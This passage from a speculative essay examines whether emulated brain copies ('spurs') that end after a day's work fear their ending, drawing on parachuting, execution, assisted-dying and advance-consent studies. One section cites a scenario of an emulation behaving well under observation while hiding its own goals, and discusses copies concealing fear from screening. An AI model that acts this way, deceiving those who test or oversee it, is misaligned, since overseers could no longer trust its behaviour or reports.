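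These novices are the clearest human example of compliance without felt acceptance. A spur that had promised its original a report and had never heard of a colleague refusing would also be under a lot of pressure to go through with it. An employer who saw it end on time would not know that it had wanted to call it off for the last quarter of an hour. But Fenz collected the ratings from people who had landed, so they can't show how many others refused to jump. Landing may also have affected what the jumpers remembered.

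The novices' reluctance was greatest at the ready signal, which was in effect their last chance to refuse. It eased as they stood on the step outside the aircraft, when they were certain to jump. In free fall, when the danger was greatest, they were again more eager than reluctant. A spur that could object until ten o'clock might likewise feel worst just before ten, while it could still object, rather than at ten itself.

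The players in the maze felt the most panic when capture was imminent, so certainty about the outcome isn't always a relief. But players expected a shock, while jumpers expected to land safely. A spur that accepts the forgetting view should react more like a jumper, and one that privately thinks it is about to die should react more like a player.

Fenz also found reasons not to trust what frightened people say. On the day of a jump, he asked novices and people who did not parachute to make up stories about pictures, which were scored without knowledge of who had written them. The novices wrote less fearful stories than the others about a picture related to parachuting (an average of 1.35 against 1.92 on a scale from 0 to 4), but more fearful ones about a picture of two boys running (1.6 against 1.0). Novices also wrote all nine of the parachuting stories that explicitly denied anyone in the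 picture was afraid. Interpreting stories is uncertain, but an employer should probably not be much reassured if a spur says, unprompted, that it isn't frightened.

Experience may change when the fear comes. In 1967, Fenz and the psychologist Seymour Epstein published heart rate recordings from ten novice and ten experienced parachutists. The novices' heart rates rose until the jump, while the experienced jumpers' rose earlier and began to fall before they left the aircraft. If spurs could learn this pattern, their fear might come early and ease before they ended.

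A later study of 36 male parachutists did not confirm the difference. Novices reported feeling more aroused than experienced jumpers, and their hearts beat faster, but the two groups' heart rates rose and fell almost in parallel. Even if the pattern is real, it may not apply to spurs, because experienced jumpers have landed safely many times and no spur can remember anything comparable.

Training might provide the calm without the experience of landing safely. *Anxiety patterns and performance*, a textbook extract from Human Kinetics, describes a 1988 study in which Fenz taught novices to control their anxiety before their first parachute jump. On that jump, they already showed the anxiety pattern of experienced parachutists. An employer could train a template in the same way, and every spur copied from it would start with the skill. But the trained novices still expected to survive, and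 nobody knows how much of their calm depended on that.

The parachutists could also decide not to repeat a bad experience. Fenz cites a large parachuting centre where fewer than 15% of 2,800 first-time jumpers made a second jump. One beginner told him that the jump had been among the most exciting experiences of his life and that he would never do it again. A spur's original would lack this freedom. Even if its spurs had all been terrified at the end, it would remember none of their terror and could go on making them every morning with a clear conscience.

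### Last words

The studies so far suggest that people are less brave than they expect, but research on people who are about to die suggests that dying may be less dreadful than healthy people imagine. *Dying Is Unexpectedly Positive* (Goranson and Gray, 2017) compared the words of dying people with those of people who were only imagining that they were dying.

Researchers found 25 people who had blogged about their terminal illness until they died. Twenty had cancer and five had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that gradually paralyses the body. The researchers also asked 45 healthy people to write a post as if they had terminal cancer and a few months to live. In the patients' last three months, negative words such as "scared" made up 1.70% of their writing, compared with 2.25% for the healthy writers. The two groups used positive words about equally often. As the patients neared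 death, they used more positive words, but their use of negative words did not clearly change.

The researchers also collected the last statements of 396 prisoners whom Texas executed between 1982 and 2013. They compared these with 188 poems by death row prisoners and statements by 117 people who imagined they faced execution the next day.

| Writers | Negative words | Positive words |
|---|---|---|
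| Prisoners making a last statement | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Prisoners writing poems on death row | 5.1% | 10.3% |
| People imagining their execution | 7.0% | 6.4% |

A program counted these words, and it would count "I am happy" and "I am not happy" as equally positive. So Goranson and Gray also asked people to rate the feelings in a selection of the texts. The ratings mostly agreed with the program, though the trained raters found the prisoners' statements no less negative than the imagined ones. Averaged over all the comparisons, the writing of people facing death was 0.48 standard deviations less negative than that of people imagining it. If the scores follow normal curves, the typical text by someone facing death was less negative than about 68% of the imagined ones. This is a moderate difference, and other volunteers could not tell real last statements from imagined ones when they read them.

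The prisoners are the only large group in this evidence who knew roughly to the minute when they would die and spoke just before it. If terror always took over at the end, we would expect more of it in their words. Many spoke about religion and the people they loved, which partly explains why their statements were more positive. A spur could also talk about people it loved, with the advantage that they were not about to lose anyone.

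But a last statement is a performance for an audience that often includes relatives, and it is the prisoner's last chance to leave them with a good memory. The researchers also had to leave out 104 of the 500 prisoners executed in this period, because they had made no statement or said little more than "no". Those prisoners may have been calm or distressed. Blogs have similar problems, because people who write publicly about dying are unusual, and they can choose when to write. A blogger called Bennett, who had terminal pancreatic cancer, told KFF Health News that she felt a wave of crushing fear four or five times a day. She breathed deeply and let it pass. If a spur felt one such wave in its hour, the fear might well pass without affecting anything the spur wrote.

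The prisoners also couldn't call off their executions, so their words show how people talk when they have no choice, not what they would have chosen. This may be why the last statements seem to conflict with the embarrassment experiments. People can underestimate how much fear will influence a decision and still overestimate how miserable they will be once they have nothing left to decide. The parachutists' ratings fit both tendencies, since their fear peaked at the last decision and fell afterwards.

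Time may also explain part of the difference. The typical blogger wrote for 57 weeks before dying, and prisoners can spend years on death row. Both groups had time to get used to the idea of dying and make peace with people. A spur that lasts an hour has no time for this, although its original may have spent decades thinking about what being a spur would be like.

### People who arrange to die

Unlike the prisoners, people who seek a doctor's help to die can change their minds. In Oregon, adults who have less than six months to live can ask a doctor for a lethal drug, which they must take themselves. The Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Death with Dignity Act 2025 Data Summary* (2026) reports that 637 people received a prescription in 2025. By late January 2026, 358 of them (56%) had died from taking the drug, and 100 (16%) had died without taking it. The authority did not yet know whether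 the other 179 (28%) had taken it.

Among the 458 people whose outcome is known, 22% died without taking the drug. Fear at the last moment is only one possible explanation. Some may have died in their sleep before the day they had planned, or become too ill to swallow. Some may have found that a hospice controlled their pain better than they had feared, and no longer wanted the drug. Others may have wanted it only as insurance, and felt calmer for having it. The 22% counts all of these people together with anyone who was about to take the drug and stopped out of terror.

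The timing also varies widely. Of the 400 people who died from taking the drug in 2025, 42 had received their prescriptions in earlier years. At the end of the year they received those prescriptions, they would have looked like people who had changed their minds, but they were only waiting. Their illness set no fixed hour, so they could put off the decision every evening without reversing it, which a spur that ends at ten cannot do.

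Health Canada's *Sixth Annual Report on Medical Assistance in Dying in Canada* (2025) counts people who withdrew their request for an assisted death separately from people who died of another cause first. Of the 22,535 requests that reached an outcome in 2024, 16,499 led to an assisted death, 4,017 ended when the person died of another cause, 1,327 were ineligible and 692 were withdrawn.

If we compare only the people who went ahead with those who withdrew, 4% withdrew. This is probably too high as an estimate of last-minute panic, because it includes people who changed their minds weeks earlier for reasons that had nothing to do with fear. It could be too low if some of those who died of other causes had been putting off the date because they were afraid. If every one of them had been, the share would rise to 22%, which is very unlikely. (Oregon's 22% is the same only by coincidence, because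 it counts something different.)

The 4% combines two groups with different withdrawal rates. Canada allows an assisted death for some people whose natural death is not near, such as those with severe long-term neurological illnesses. In this group, 116 people withdrew and 732 went ahead, so about 14% of those who could have gone ahead withdrew. Among people whose natural death was near, the share was 2.5%. The higher figure may seem more relevant to a spur, which is healthy and could run for centuries. But it doesn't show that these people were more afraid, because assessments for people who are not near death often take months, which gives them longer to change their minds and to find treatments that help.

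These figures do show that fear of death doesn't reliably stop people from going through with a death they have planned. In Canada, more than 16,000 people did so in a single year. In nearly all cases, a doctor or nurse gave the drugs while the person could still say no. In Oregon, people have to drink the drug themselves and typically lose consciousness about five minutes later. A spur has to do even less than the Canadians, because it ends unless it objects, and people often go along with whatever happens if they do nothing.

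But these patients have a reason to die that a healthy spur lacks. Most of them are very ill, and in Oregon 89% were concerned about losing their autonomy and the same share about being less able to do the things that made life enjoyable. Death would end these troubles. A spur enjoys its work and would probably enjoy tomorrow. Its reason to end is that the original will have tomorrow anyway, which persuades it only as far as it accepts the forgetting view. The patients are also a self-selected group, since people who would be terrified are unlikely to ask for help to die. The employer would benefit from the same kind of selection only if the people who agreed to be copied would also be calm as copies, and selfish volunteers would not be calm.

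### Working until ten o'clock

Work could protect a spur's calm by distracting it. None of the people in these studies spent the last hour before the feared event writing a report, as a spur might. Students who had written about their own deaths had fewer thoughts of death after reading about a renovated hotel, and an interesting problem should hold a spur's attention better than that kind of reading.

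Fear can also disrupt work. *Fear and performance in novice parachutists (1987)* describes tests of 114 trainees on a two-day course. Some took the tests on the first day, when nobody was jumping, and others just before they boarded the aircraft for their first jump. Those about to jump were more anxious and had faster heartbeats. They remembered shorter strings of digits, made more mistakes in logical reasoning and searched for letters more slowly. If a spur's dread started to climb at 9:40, it might write a worse report.

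The trainees' tests were dull compared with the jump. Fenz found something similar when he asked novices to say the first thing that came to mind for each word on a list. Two weeks before a jump, they gave an average of 6.1 answers connected with parachuting. The day before, they gave 7.9, and on the day itself 12.8. People who did not parachute gave 4.8. Even during a task about something else, the novices thought of the jump more as it approached.

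Whether a spur's attention stays on its work or turns to its ending probably depends on how much the ending means to it. A spur that regards its ending at ten o'clock as forgetting has no more reason to think about it than an office worker has to think about going home, though it might still check the time, as office workers do. A deadline makes the ending harder to ignore, because the spur has to keep checking how much time is left, and each check reminds it that it will end at ten.

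Being healthy also makes it easier for a spur to stay calm in some ways and harder in others. Unlike many dying patients, it has no pain, breathlessness or nausea to set off panic. But it also has none of the exhaustion that makes some of them ready to die. It is alert and has the energy to think of objections and argue for them.

The most dangerous time is therefore probably after the spur hands in its report, when it has nothing to occupy it and the main thing it was cooperating for is done. If it finishes at 9:50 and has even a modest doubt about the forgetting view, it has ten minutes to think about that doubt. Most such spurs would probably still end on time, because they had promised to and wouldn't have to do anything to end. But some would spend those minutes wishing they could call it off, as the novices did in the aircraft.

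## Could the ending be arranged so that the fear never starts?

A spur that has finished its report has little to do except wait for its ending. An employer might therefore change how, when or whether the spur ends, rather than alter its mind. Some arrangements would give the spur less reason to be afraid, while others would only keep it from being afraid at a particular moment. They also differ in cost and in how much say the spur has.

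### Ending in ordinary sleep

An original remembers going to bed thousands of times and waking up every time. Its spur inherits these memories, so lying down and closing its eyes should feel more natural than anything an employer could rehearse with it. If the employer stopped the spur while it slept that night, it would notice nothing, and it would have had a clear head all evening.

People go to bed calmly because they expect to wake up, so a spur that knows it won't wake up may not be calm. Frightened people lie awake, and trying harder to sleep usually makes this worse. Ending in sleep would therefore work best for spurs that were already fairly calm.

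Checking whether spurs can fall asleep would at least help the employer recognise the frightened ones. A frightened spur could say that it feels fine, but it couldn't fake sleep, because its brain activity would show whether it was asleep. The test isn't perfect, because exhausted people sometimes sleep even when terrified.

The spur's last chance to object would come at bedtime. The employer could not treat going to bed as agreement, because the spur, like the copy in Karnofsky's dialogue, would have to sleep eventually whatever it wanted.

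The extra computing needed depends on how long the spur works. A spur that works for 12 hours and then has a four-hour evening needs a third more computing than one that stops when its work is done. A one-hour spur that starts fresh in the morning would not be sleepy for another 15 hours or so, which means about 16 hours of computing for one hour of work. The employer could copy the original late in the evening instead, but the spur would then be sleepy while it worked.

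### Ending without warning

Dread can build as ten o'clock approaches only if the spur knows that it will end at ten. If the employer instead gives the spur a one-in-60 chance of ending in each minute, it will last an hour on average. However long it has already run, it can still expect another hour on average, so the end it expects gets no closer.

This would be a wasteful way to get reports written. About 40% of spurs would end in the first half hour, and about 36% would still be running after an hour. The employer could start the lottery only after the spur handed in its report, but the spur would then know exactly when the danger began.

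The bigger problem is that a spur also needs a clock to know when it is safe. A spur that knows it will end at ten can forget about it at twenty past nine. Christian Grillon and colleagues (2004) found that volunteers who received electric shocks without warning, and so never knew when they were safe, were jumpier throughout the wait than volunteers who saw a signal before each shock.

Japan similarly tells condemned prisoners of their execution only on the morning it takes place. Sakae Menda, whom a court acquitted in 1983 after more than 30 years on death row, recalled being terrified every morning until the guards' footsteps had passed his cell. Prisoners expect to be hanged, so their fear is a poor measure of a spur's. But if a spur sees its ending as death, not knowing the time would probably spread the fear over the whole hour.

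An employer could prevent the fear by letting the spur believe that it was the original. The spur would work until ten without worrying and then stop. It could neither accept its ending nor object to it, because it would not know that it was going to end.

The deception would also frighten the originals once they learned of it. Suppose an original makes eight spurs at once and none of the nine is told which it is. They share the same memories, so they can't work it out for themselves, and each of them, including the original, should think it has only a one-in-nine chance of surviving the day. Hanson expects emulations to want reliable records of which copies they came from, and this would be a good reason to insist on such records.

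### Slow retirement

The employer could also let the spur live on at a much lower speed, among other retired copies. This would remove the ending, so the spur would not need the forgetting view.

A copy retired to a slow speed would still lose its old life, because the original keeps the job and the marriage. The copy could hardly stay in touch, since at one-thousandth of the original's speed, a conversation that lasted ten minutes for the copy would take the original about a week. Karnofsky suggests that married people would have to coordinate their temporary copies so that the copies could retire together. A spur made for an hour's work might then need a second copy to keep it company, which would double the cost.

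Hanson assumes that the cost of running an emulation is proportional to its speed, so 1,000 retired spurs running at one-thousandth speed cost as much as one worker at full speed. An original that makes eight spurs a day retires its thousandth after 125 days. The table continues the calculation, measuring time as the original experiences it and cost in full-speed workers.

| Time since the first spur | Retired spurs | Cost at 1/1,000 speed | Oldest retiree's time in retirement | Cost at 1/1,000,000 speed | Oldest retiree's time in retirement |
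|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 days | 1,000 | 1 | 3 hours | 0.001 | 11 seconds |
| 1 year | 2,920 | 2.9 | 9 hours | 0.003 | 32 seconds |
| 10 years | 29,200 | 29 | 3.7 days | 0.03 | 5 minutes |
| 50 years | 146,000 | 146 | 18 days | 0.15 | 26 minutes |

When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, no original could support 146 other people. Running the retirees at one-millionth speed makes the burden trivial, but they then experience very little. An hour of experience takes the same amount of computing at any speed, so slowing retirees down spreads the cost of their lives over a longer period without reducing it.

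Spreading the cost helps if computing becomes cheaper in the meantime. Hanson expects the emulation economy to double every few weeks. If the price of computing halved every three weeks, the cost of retirees from an original running at human speed would peak after about a month, at 9% of what a full-speed worker cost at the start. It would then fall even as more spurs retired.

But an original running at a thousand times human speed experiences those three weeks as 57 years. Its retirement bill would keep rising for 83 years of its own time and peak at about 89 times a worker's starting cost. Cheaper computing would also lower wages in a competitive market, so a thousand retirees would remain about as expensive relative to a worker's earnings.

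Waiting for cheaper computing is also risky. Hanson calls slow retirement "very cheap" but warns that instability in the surrounding civilisation limits how long retirees can expect to live. He roughly estimates that the era of emulations might last a year or two of clock time. Two years would give a retiree running a thousand times slower than human speed less than 18 more hours of life.

Retirement could also make a later ending harder to accept. If the money ran out after the retiree had lived another year, the ending would no longer be comparable to forgetting a party.

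### A pause in place of deletion

Storing a spur costs much less than running it. At ten o'clock, the employer could save the spur's final state and stop the program, with the option of restarting it later. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save an archive copy at least every five minutes of their own time, which comes to 144 copies over a 12-hour working day. Saving the final states of eight spurs would raise the total to 152 and cost far less than supporting eight more retirees.

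At ten o'clock, the spur would notice no difference between being paused and being deleted. Any comfort would have to come beforehand, from the belief that someone might restart it. If it sees a 10% chance that deletion would be its death and a 20% chance that someone will restart it from the archive, being archived instead of deleted lowers its estimated chance of dying only from 10% to 8%. If it is 99% sure of a restart, that estimate falls to 0.1%.

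If a restart is almost certain, somebody must eventually pay to run the spur, so an archive saves less money as it becomes more comforting. An employer could also promise a restart and never carry it out, and the spur would not find out. Its calm would then resemble the calm of the copies that had learned from mock endings to expect a rescue.

An archive might also give the spur something to fear. Hanson expects most emulations to fear mind theft, because a thief could enslave or torture a stolen copy. A spur that was relaxed about deletion might reasonably prefer it to spending centuries in a badly guarded file. The archive's main advantage is that a mistake can be reversed. If a spur objects at five to ten, the employer can stop paying to run it without ending it, and decide later what to do.

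### Letting the spur decide

At ten o'clock, an employer could offer every spur a choice between ending, being archived and slow retirement. Knowing they had a way out might calm some spurs enough that they never used it. Others would find the choice itself stressful, as the novice parachutists did when they could still refuse to jump.

The cost depends on how many spurs choose to continue and how fast they run. If 5% chose to retire at one-thousandth speed, an original who made eight spurs a day would take nearly seven years to accumulate 1,000 retirees, who together would cost about as much to run as one full-speed worker. If the same 5% stayed at full speed, they would add that cost every two and a half days. An employer could therefore afford to offer slow retirement for a long time, but could not afford to keep the retirees running at full speed.

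Giving spurs a free choice between ending and retiring would not make them feel acceptance, but it would make acceptance easier to recognise, because choosing to end is stronger evidence of it than ending without an alternative. A frightened spur might still choose to end so that the person it was copied from would not have to pay for its retirement. The employer could remove this motive by setting aside the cost of retirement for every spur and giving the money to a stranger if the spur chose to end.

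The choice would also have to remain free over time. If employers stopped hiring originals whose spurs often retired, every spur would know that choosing retirement might keep its original from being hired. Nearly all spurs might then choose to end, and employers would learn very little from their choices.

### Consent from someone who can no longer decide

An employer might prefer to rely on what the spur agreed to in the morning and not ask again. The Netherlands and Canada have faced a similar question about people who agreed to an assisted death and then lost the ability to decide.

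In April 2016, a Dutch nursing-home doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia. Pans (2022), in a summary for a medical conference, describes her as confused, frightened and often in tears. Her wish to die came and went, and she could no longer express it well. She had written requests for euthanasia in 2012 and 2015, but their wording was unclear. In the first, she asked for euthanasia once she could no longer live at home with her husband but was still competent to some degree.

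The doctor did not talk with her about her wish to die and secretly put a sleeping drug in her coffee. She sat up when the doctor gave the injection, and it was unclear whether she was resisting or had been startled.

The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) upheld a lower court's decision that the doctor had acted with due care and committed no crime. It ruled that a doctor may act on a written request from a patient with advanced dementia if the request specifically covers that situation. The doctor may look beyond the exact wording to other evidence of what the patient meant. The patient must also be suffering unbearably, with no prospect of improvement. There is also reason to consult two independent doctors instead of one.

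A patient's later words or behaviour can still prevent euthanasia if they show that the patient's condition differs from the one described in the request. But the court told doctors to consider that such patients may behave irrationally or unpredictably, and said this could be a reason to give medication beforehand. It did not require the doctor to confirm with the woman on the day that she still wanted to die.

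The regional committees that review every Dutch euthanasia case (RTE) then amended their guidance. Their *Inlegvel EuthanasieCode 2018 naar aanleiding van de arresten van de Hoge Raad* explains that a doctor may treat a written declaration as the patient's request once the patient can no longer express their will. Doctors seldom rely on such declarations. RTE reported that euthanasia for dementia rose to 499 cases in 2025, but 492 of those patients could still make the request themselves.

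Canada gives more weight to what the patient does at the end. Patients normally have to consent again immediately before an assisted death. Since 2021, patients whose natural death is reasonably foreseeable and who may lose the capacity to consent have been able to waive this step. The *Criminal Code* requires a written agreement with a doctor or nurse practitioner that names a day for the death. If the patient has lost capacity by then, the clinician may go ahead unless the patient shows refusal or resistance by words, sounds or gestures.

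Involuntary reactions to touch do not count as resistance. But once a patient has refused, no clinician can act on the earlier agreement. The Department of Justice Canada explained that a patient who later regains capacity could consent then or make a new agreement.

Canada may soon allow people to consent much further ahead. Bill C-41 would let someone with Alzheimer's disease, for example, describe the circumstances under which they would later want an assisted death. According to Department of Justice Canada's *Canada moves to allow advance requests for MAID with rigorous safeguards* (2026), the person would still have to be suffering intolerably when the time came. Horizon's *Assisted-dying legislation advances in Parliament amid controversy over safeguards* (2026) reported that the bill passed its second reading by 225 votes to 89 on 17 November 2026, but it is not yet law.

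Quebec has allowed such requests since October 2024. Magennis and Carlson (2026) explain in *Breaking down Bill C-41* that clinicians there must respect a refusal but may first judge whether the patient's behaviour is one. This leaves more room for interpretation than a rule under which any resistance stops the procedure, though even the Canadian waiver requires someone to distinguish a refusal from a reflex.

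### Agreeing in the morning and objecting in the evening

Suppose a spur agrees at 9:00 a.m. to end at 9:00 p.m., then objects at 8:50 p.m. Neither country's assisted dying law would permit its ending, because it is healthy. But an employer could still adopt either country's approach to conflicts between earlier and later wishes.

| What the spur does at ten to nine | Dutch approach | Canadian approach |
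|---|---|---|
| Understands its situation and says no | The employer must stop | The employer must stop |
| Panics, cannot follow an explanation and shouts "no" | The employer may go ahead if the agreement covered this situation, and may sedate the spur first | The agreement lapses |
| Flinches when someone touches its shoulder | The employer may go ahead | The employer may go ahead if the flinch was involuntary |
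| Is already asleep, as the agreement provided | The employer may go ahead | The employer may go ahead |

The first row covers most of the objections we expect from a spur. Under these laws, advance consent matters only after someone has lost the ability to decide, and a spur that could write a report in the afternoon can normally still decide that evening. It may be frightened, but so are many patients who refuse surgery, and doctors do not operate on them just because they agreed the day before. An employer that wanted to use the Dutch approach would be tempted to describe every objection as panic.

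The two approaches differ when the spur really can't think. Doctors disagree about a similar case in dementia patients. In The Canadian Press' *Dementia doctors, provinces differ on question of advance consent in MAID* (2026), Laurent Boisvert, who provides assisted deaths in Quebec, argues that only someone with mental capacity can consent. He would follow a patient's earlier request even if the patient later seems happy. Catherine Ferrier, who treats dementia patients in Montreal, says that people who sign such requests are guessing how they will feel years later in a condition they have never experienced.

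The morning self has a better claim in the spur's case than in a dementia patient's. Responding to the Dutch ruling on behalf of the country's bishops, Cardinal Eijk asked in *Kardinaal Eijk reageert op uitspraak Hoge Raad over euthanasie bij demente vrouw* whether a declaration signed four years earlier still expressed the patient's will. A spur's agreement is only 12 hours old. The spur knew in the morning that it might be frightened in the evening, and it may have asked the employer to ignore that fear, as Odysseus told his sailors to keep him tied to the mast when he heard the Sirens.

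The philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave a deeper reason for following the earlier self in *Life's Dominion* (1993). People care about how their lives go as a whole as well as how they feel each day, and someone who can judge both should be able to decide in advance for a time when they no longer can. If a spur has spent its life keeping its promises, one moment of panic doesn't show that it has stopped caring about them. The original may also have made the spur only because it could rely on the agreement, in which case the spur would not have existed without it.

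The evening self can answer that it is the one about to end. It knows what the last ten minutes feel like, while the morning self could only guess, and people are bad at predicting how fear will affect them. The spur's existence doesn't settle the question either, even if it was created only because it was expected to end. Parents may have a child only because they expect help on the farm, but this doesn't entitle them to the child's life.

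A decision made before the copying also involves a conflict of interest that a dementia patient's earlier self does not have. The original shared in that decision, and will outlive the spur and save the cost of keeping it. Odysseus had himself tied up so that he would survive, but the spur is bound so that someone else can carry on, unless the forgetting view is right and the original counts as the same person.

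The consequences of a mistake are another reason to side with the evening self. If a doctor mistakes a reflex for a refusal, a dementia patient may face years of the suffering they had tried to avoid. If an employer makes the same mistake with a spur, it has to store the spur or run it slowly for a while, and the spur can still agree to end tomorrow. But deleting a spur that meant its objection can't be undone. So when a spur panics, the employer should follow the Canadian rule, pause the spur and ask again when it is calm.

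Even this would let the employer cheat. It could keep restarting the spur from the saved state and asking whether it now agrees to end, until it says yes. A spur with a 10% chance of agreeing each time would have a 90% chance of agreeing at least once in 22 attempts. Because enough attempts could get consent from almost anyone, the employer would have to keep every answer and let the spur see its earlier refusals.

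## Would a calm spur show that its ending does no harm?

An employer that keeps restarting a frightened spur until it agrees to end is plainly cheating. It could get much the same result without pressuring anyone if it stopped copying people whose spurs object. After a few years, every working spur would be a copy of someone whose earlier spurs had all ended calmly. The employer could then cite billions of calm endings as proof that ending does spurs no harm. That argument holds only if the spurs are as calm as they seem and their calm is evidence about whether ending is bad for them.

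### Who remains when the objectors have gone

An employer who drops templates whose spurs object will remove people who show fear, but keep both calm people and frightened people who hide their fear well. Suppose the employer tries 1,000 templates, of which 500 are openly frightened, 100 are calm, and 400 are frightened but hide it. Half of those 400 let their fear show in one ending out of 100, and the other half in one out of 10,000. The employer drops a template the first time one of its spurs looks afraid.

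| Templates still in use | At the start | After 1 ending each | After 500 endings each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly frightened | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Calm | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Frightened, slip once in 100 endings | 200 | 198 | 1 |
| Frightened, slip once in 10,000 endings | 200 | 200 | 190 |

Each remaining template has 500 recorded endings without a visible sign of fear, but about two thirds of these templates are still frightened. With 50,000 endings each, the employer would identify nearly all the frightened templates that occasionally show fear, but would never identify those that always hide it.

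Someone who grew up thinking it shameful to show fear would hide it out of habit and pass these trials. A spur could also have a motive to hide its fear. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine an emulation, Emma, whose developer tests and alters her until she reliably serves human interests. (Emma starts as a blend of thousands of scanned brains, not a copy of one person.) She could behave well under observation without sharing the developer's goals, in order to pursue her own later. The developer also has a commercial reason to prevent the appearance of suffering, since that is cheaper than preventing suffering itself.

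Editing could go wrong in the same way. If engineers searched for an edit that stopped spurs from objecting, one that made them mute by damaging the periaqueductal grey would count as a success.

Some spurs might hide the fear from themselves. *A dual-process model of defense against conscious and unconscious death-related thoughts* (1999), which extends terror management theory, proposes that people respond to conscious thoughts of death by suppressing them or by telling themselves that death is far off. The theory's experiments have a poor replication record, but people do something like this suppression when they put off opening a medical result. A spur that suppressed its fear could sincerely report that it was calm.

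### Looking for fear that nobody reports

Reading a spur's brain activity directly, as Shulman suggested, could reveal fear that the spur hid out of politeness. But the readings would become less reliable once the employer acted on them. If the employer dropped every template whose spurs showed activity in the panic circuits, it would keep the calm people and any frightened people whose fear appeared elsewhere in the brain. To find out whether spurs were really calm, an inspector would have to keep at least one measurement secret from the employer and never use it to choose or edit templates.

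Psychologists cannot read fear from a human brain this way, but they have compared what people say about death with the results of indirect tests, and the two sometimes move in opposite directions. Jackson, Jong and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the causal relationship between religious belief and death anxiety*, asked students in New Zealand to list twelve arguments either for or against the existence of God. In a pilot study, people had thought of only about five. The researchers reasoned that people who struggle to defend a claim begin to doubt it, so struggling to argue against God's existence should push them slightly towards belief.

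In the first experiment, 120 students then answered a questionnaire about death. Nonbelievers scored 0.96 out of 2 for death anxiety after the push towards belief, and 0.75 after the push away from it. Believers tended to score lower after the push towards belief, though that difference could easily have been due to chance.

In the second experiment, 95 other students did a timed word-sorting task instead of the questionnaire. In one round, they pressed the same key for words about death and words about calm. In another, they pressed the same key for words about death and words about anxiety. People who associate death with anxiety should be quicker in the anxiety round. The push towards belief weakened this association, an indirect measure of anxiety about death, with no sign of a difference between believers and nonbelievers. In the first experiment, the same push had raised nonbelievers'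 stated anxiety.

Jackson and colleagues call their findings only suggestive. No participant took both tests, so the experiments cannot show that any one person said one thing and felt another. The researchers also did not check whether the task had changed anyone's belief, and the second experiment's result was barely statistically significant.

Word-sorting tests are also too noisy to use on individuals. According to *Effects of Cyberball on cognitive vulnerability for suicide in youth*, people's scores on two occasions correlate at only about 0.50 on average. Someone who scored two standard deviations calmer than average would typically score only one standard deviation calmer on a retest. In *Exploring Implicit Emotional Associations With Death in Patients With Current Suicidal Ideation*, 182 people took three versions of a sorting test about death. Scores on the different versions correlated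 at 0.21 to 0.42, so a score on one version accounted for at most 18% of the variation in another.

Bassett, Washburn and colleagues (2004) got worse results with another technique in *Assessing the Affective Simon Paradigm as a Measure of Individual Differences*. They had people say "good" or "bad" aloud depending on whether a word named a person or a thing. If people automatically think of death as bad, they should find it harder to say "good" in response to a word about death. The researchers found no evidence that the test was a valid measure of attitudes to death.

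Brain recordings don't depend on what a spur types, but someone still has to interpret them. *Intact neurophysiological markers of death denial in long-term ayahuasca users* studied 50 users whose brains seemed to resist connecting death with themselves, although they reported less fear of death than other people did. The strength of this resistance had no clear relationship to their death anxiety, so it may not be a sign of hidden fear. Users who showed more of it tended to be more satisfied with their lives, but this result did not hold after correction for the number of comparisons. The same team had earlier found no such resistance in 38 experienced meditators, so it may be possible to change it. An inspector who found the same signal in a spur would not know whether it had anything to do with fear.

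Even clear evidence that a spur was thinking about death would not show that it was afraid. *Differences in proximal and intimacy-related defense mechanisms among patients with cancer* grouped 168 patients by their attitude to death. Those who accepted death scored 2.6 on a test of how readily it came to mind, compared with 1.0 for those who avoided the subject. A spur that was thinking about its ending might therefore be one of the few that had accepted it.

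### Was the fear ever informative?

If every check agrees and the spur really feels no dread, its employer might say that losing the dread loses nothing of value, because it was an evolutionary leftover. Our ancestors left more children if they feared death, so natural selection would have favoured that fear whether or not death was bad for the person who died. The fear is therefore no evidence that death is bad for that person. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, one that traces a feeling or belief to a cause unrelated to its accuracy.

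Hayworth's case against the instinct to protect one body is a version of this argument. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) support it with a broader point in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, where they argue that many of our moral intuitions rest on assumptions about human nature that need not hold for digital minds. One such assumption might be that when a person stops, nobody is left who remembers their childhood. If the fear of ending is a false alarm, removing it is a kindness, like curing someone's terror of harmless spiders.

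The argument removes a reason to think that ending is harmful, without giving any reason to think it is harmless. Selection also made us dislike being burned, and burns are still bad for us. The woman from Inverness hardly felt pain, but burns still damaged her skin.

By the same reasoning, a spur's calm is not evidence that its ending is harmless if an employer selected or edited it for calm. The employer does this because calm spurs finish their reports and don't argue, and it would do so whether or not ending harmed them. Someone who was 50% confident that endings were harmless should still be 50% confident after meeting a billion such spurs, because the employer would have produced them either way.

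Calm would be stronger evidence if nobody, including an employer, had arranged it. Suppose engineers copied ordinary people without screening them, told the copies the truth, gave them time to think and made it easy to refuse. If most of the copies came to see their endings as forgetting, that would be some evidence that the forgetting view holds up when those with the most at stake think it through, though they could still be wrong.

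### What a spur could lose without minding

The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death cannot harm us, because it has not happened while we exist and we no longer exist once it has. If he was right, a spur loses nothing when it ends at ten o'clock, whether it is terrified or calm, and its terror is the only concern.

Many philosophers who disagree with Epicurus hold the deprivation account, which Thomas Nagel defended in the essay *Death* (1970). On this account, death is bad for people because it takes away good things they would otherwise have had. The size of the harm is the value of the life the person would have had without this death, minus the value of the life they actually had. Any fear a spur feels before ten o'clock is part of both lives, so it cancels out.

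Nagel also imagined an intelligent adult whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. The man doesn't mind his condition, as long as someone feeds him and keeps him dry. Most of us still think something terrible has happened to him. If we are right, people can suffer a great loss without being able to regret it, and a spur's contentment cannot show that it has nothing to lose.

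How much the spur loses depends on what would have happened if it had not been deleted. If it would have run at full speed for another 50 years of its own time, it loses those years. If it would have retired to a very slow computer for two years before civilisation collapsed, it might lose only a few hours of its own time. If nobody would have paid to keep running it, it loses almost nothing from the deletion itself, though it might reasonably object to a society in which nobody would pay.

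These answers all treat the spur's future as separate from the original's. On the forgetting view, the original's next 50 years count as the spur's, so the spur loses only its memories of one hour. Bradley and Saad argue that Emma's developer wrongs her partly by destroying her, because ordinary morality condemns destroying a person without an excuse such as self-defence. They allow that a person might survive memory erasure, or even splitting in two, but they object that the developer deletes whole copies and leaves no remnant of the person. Deleting a spur leaves an original who lacks only that hour of memories, so the objection to the spur's employer is weaker. How much weaker depends on whether the spur survives as the original, which cannot be inferred from its calm.

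### Copies that love life

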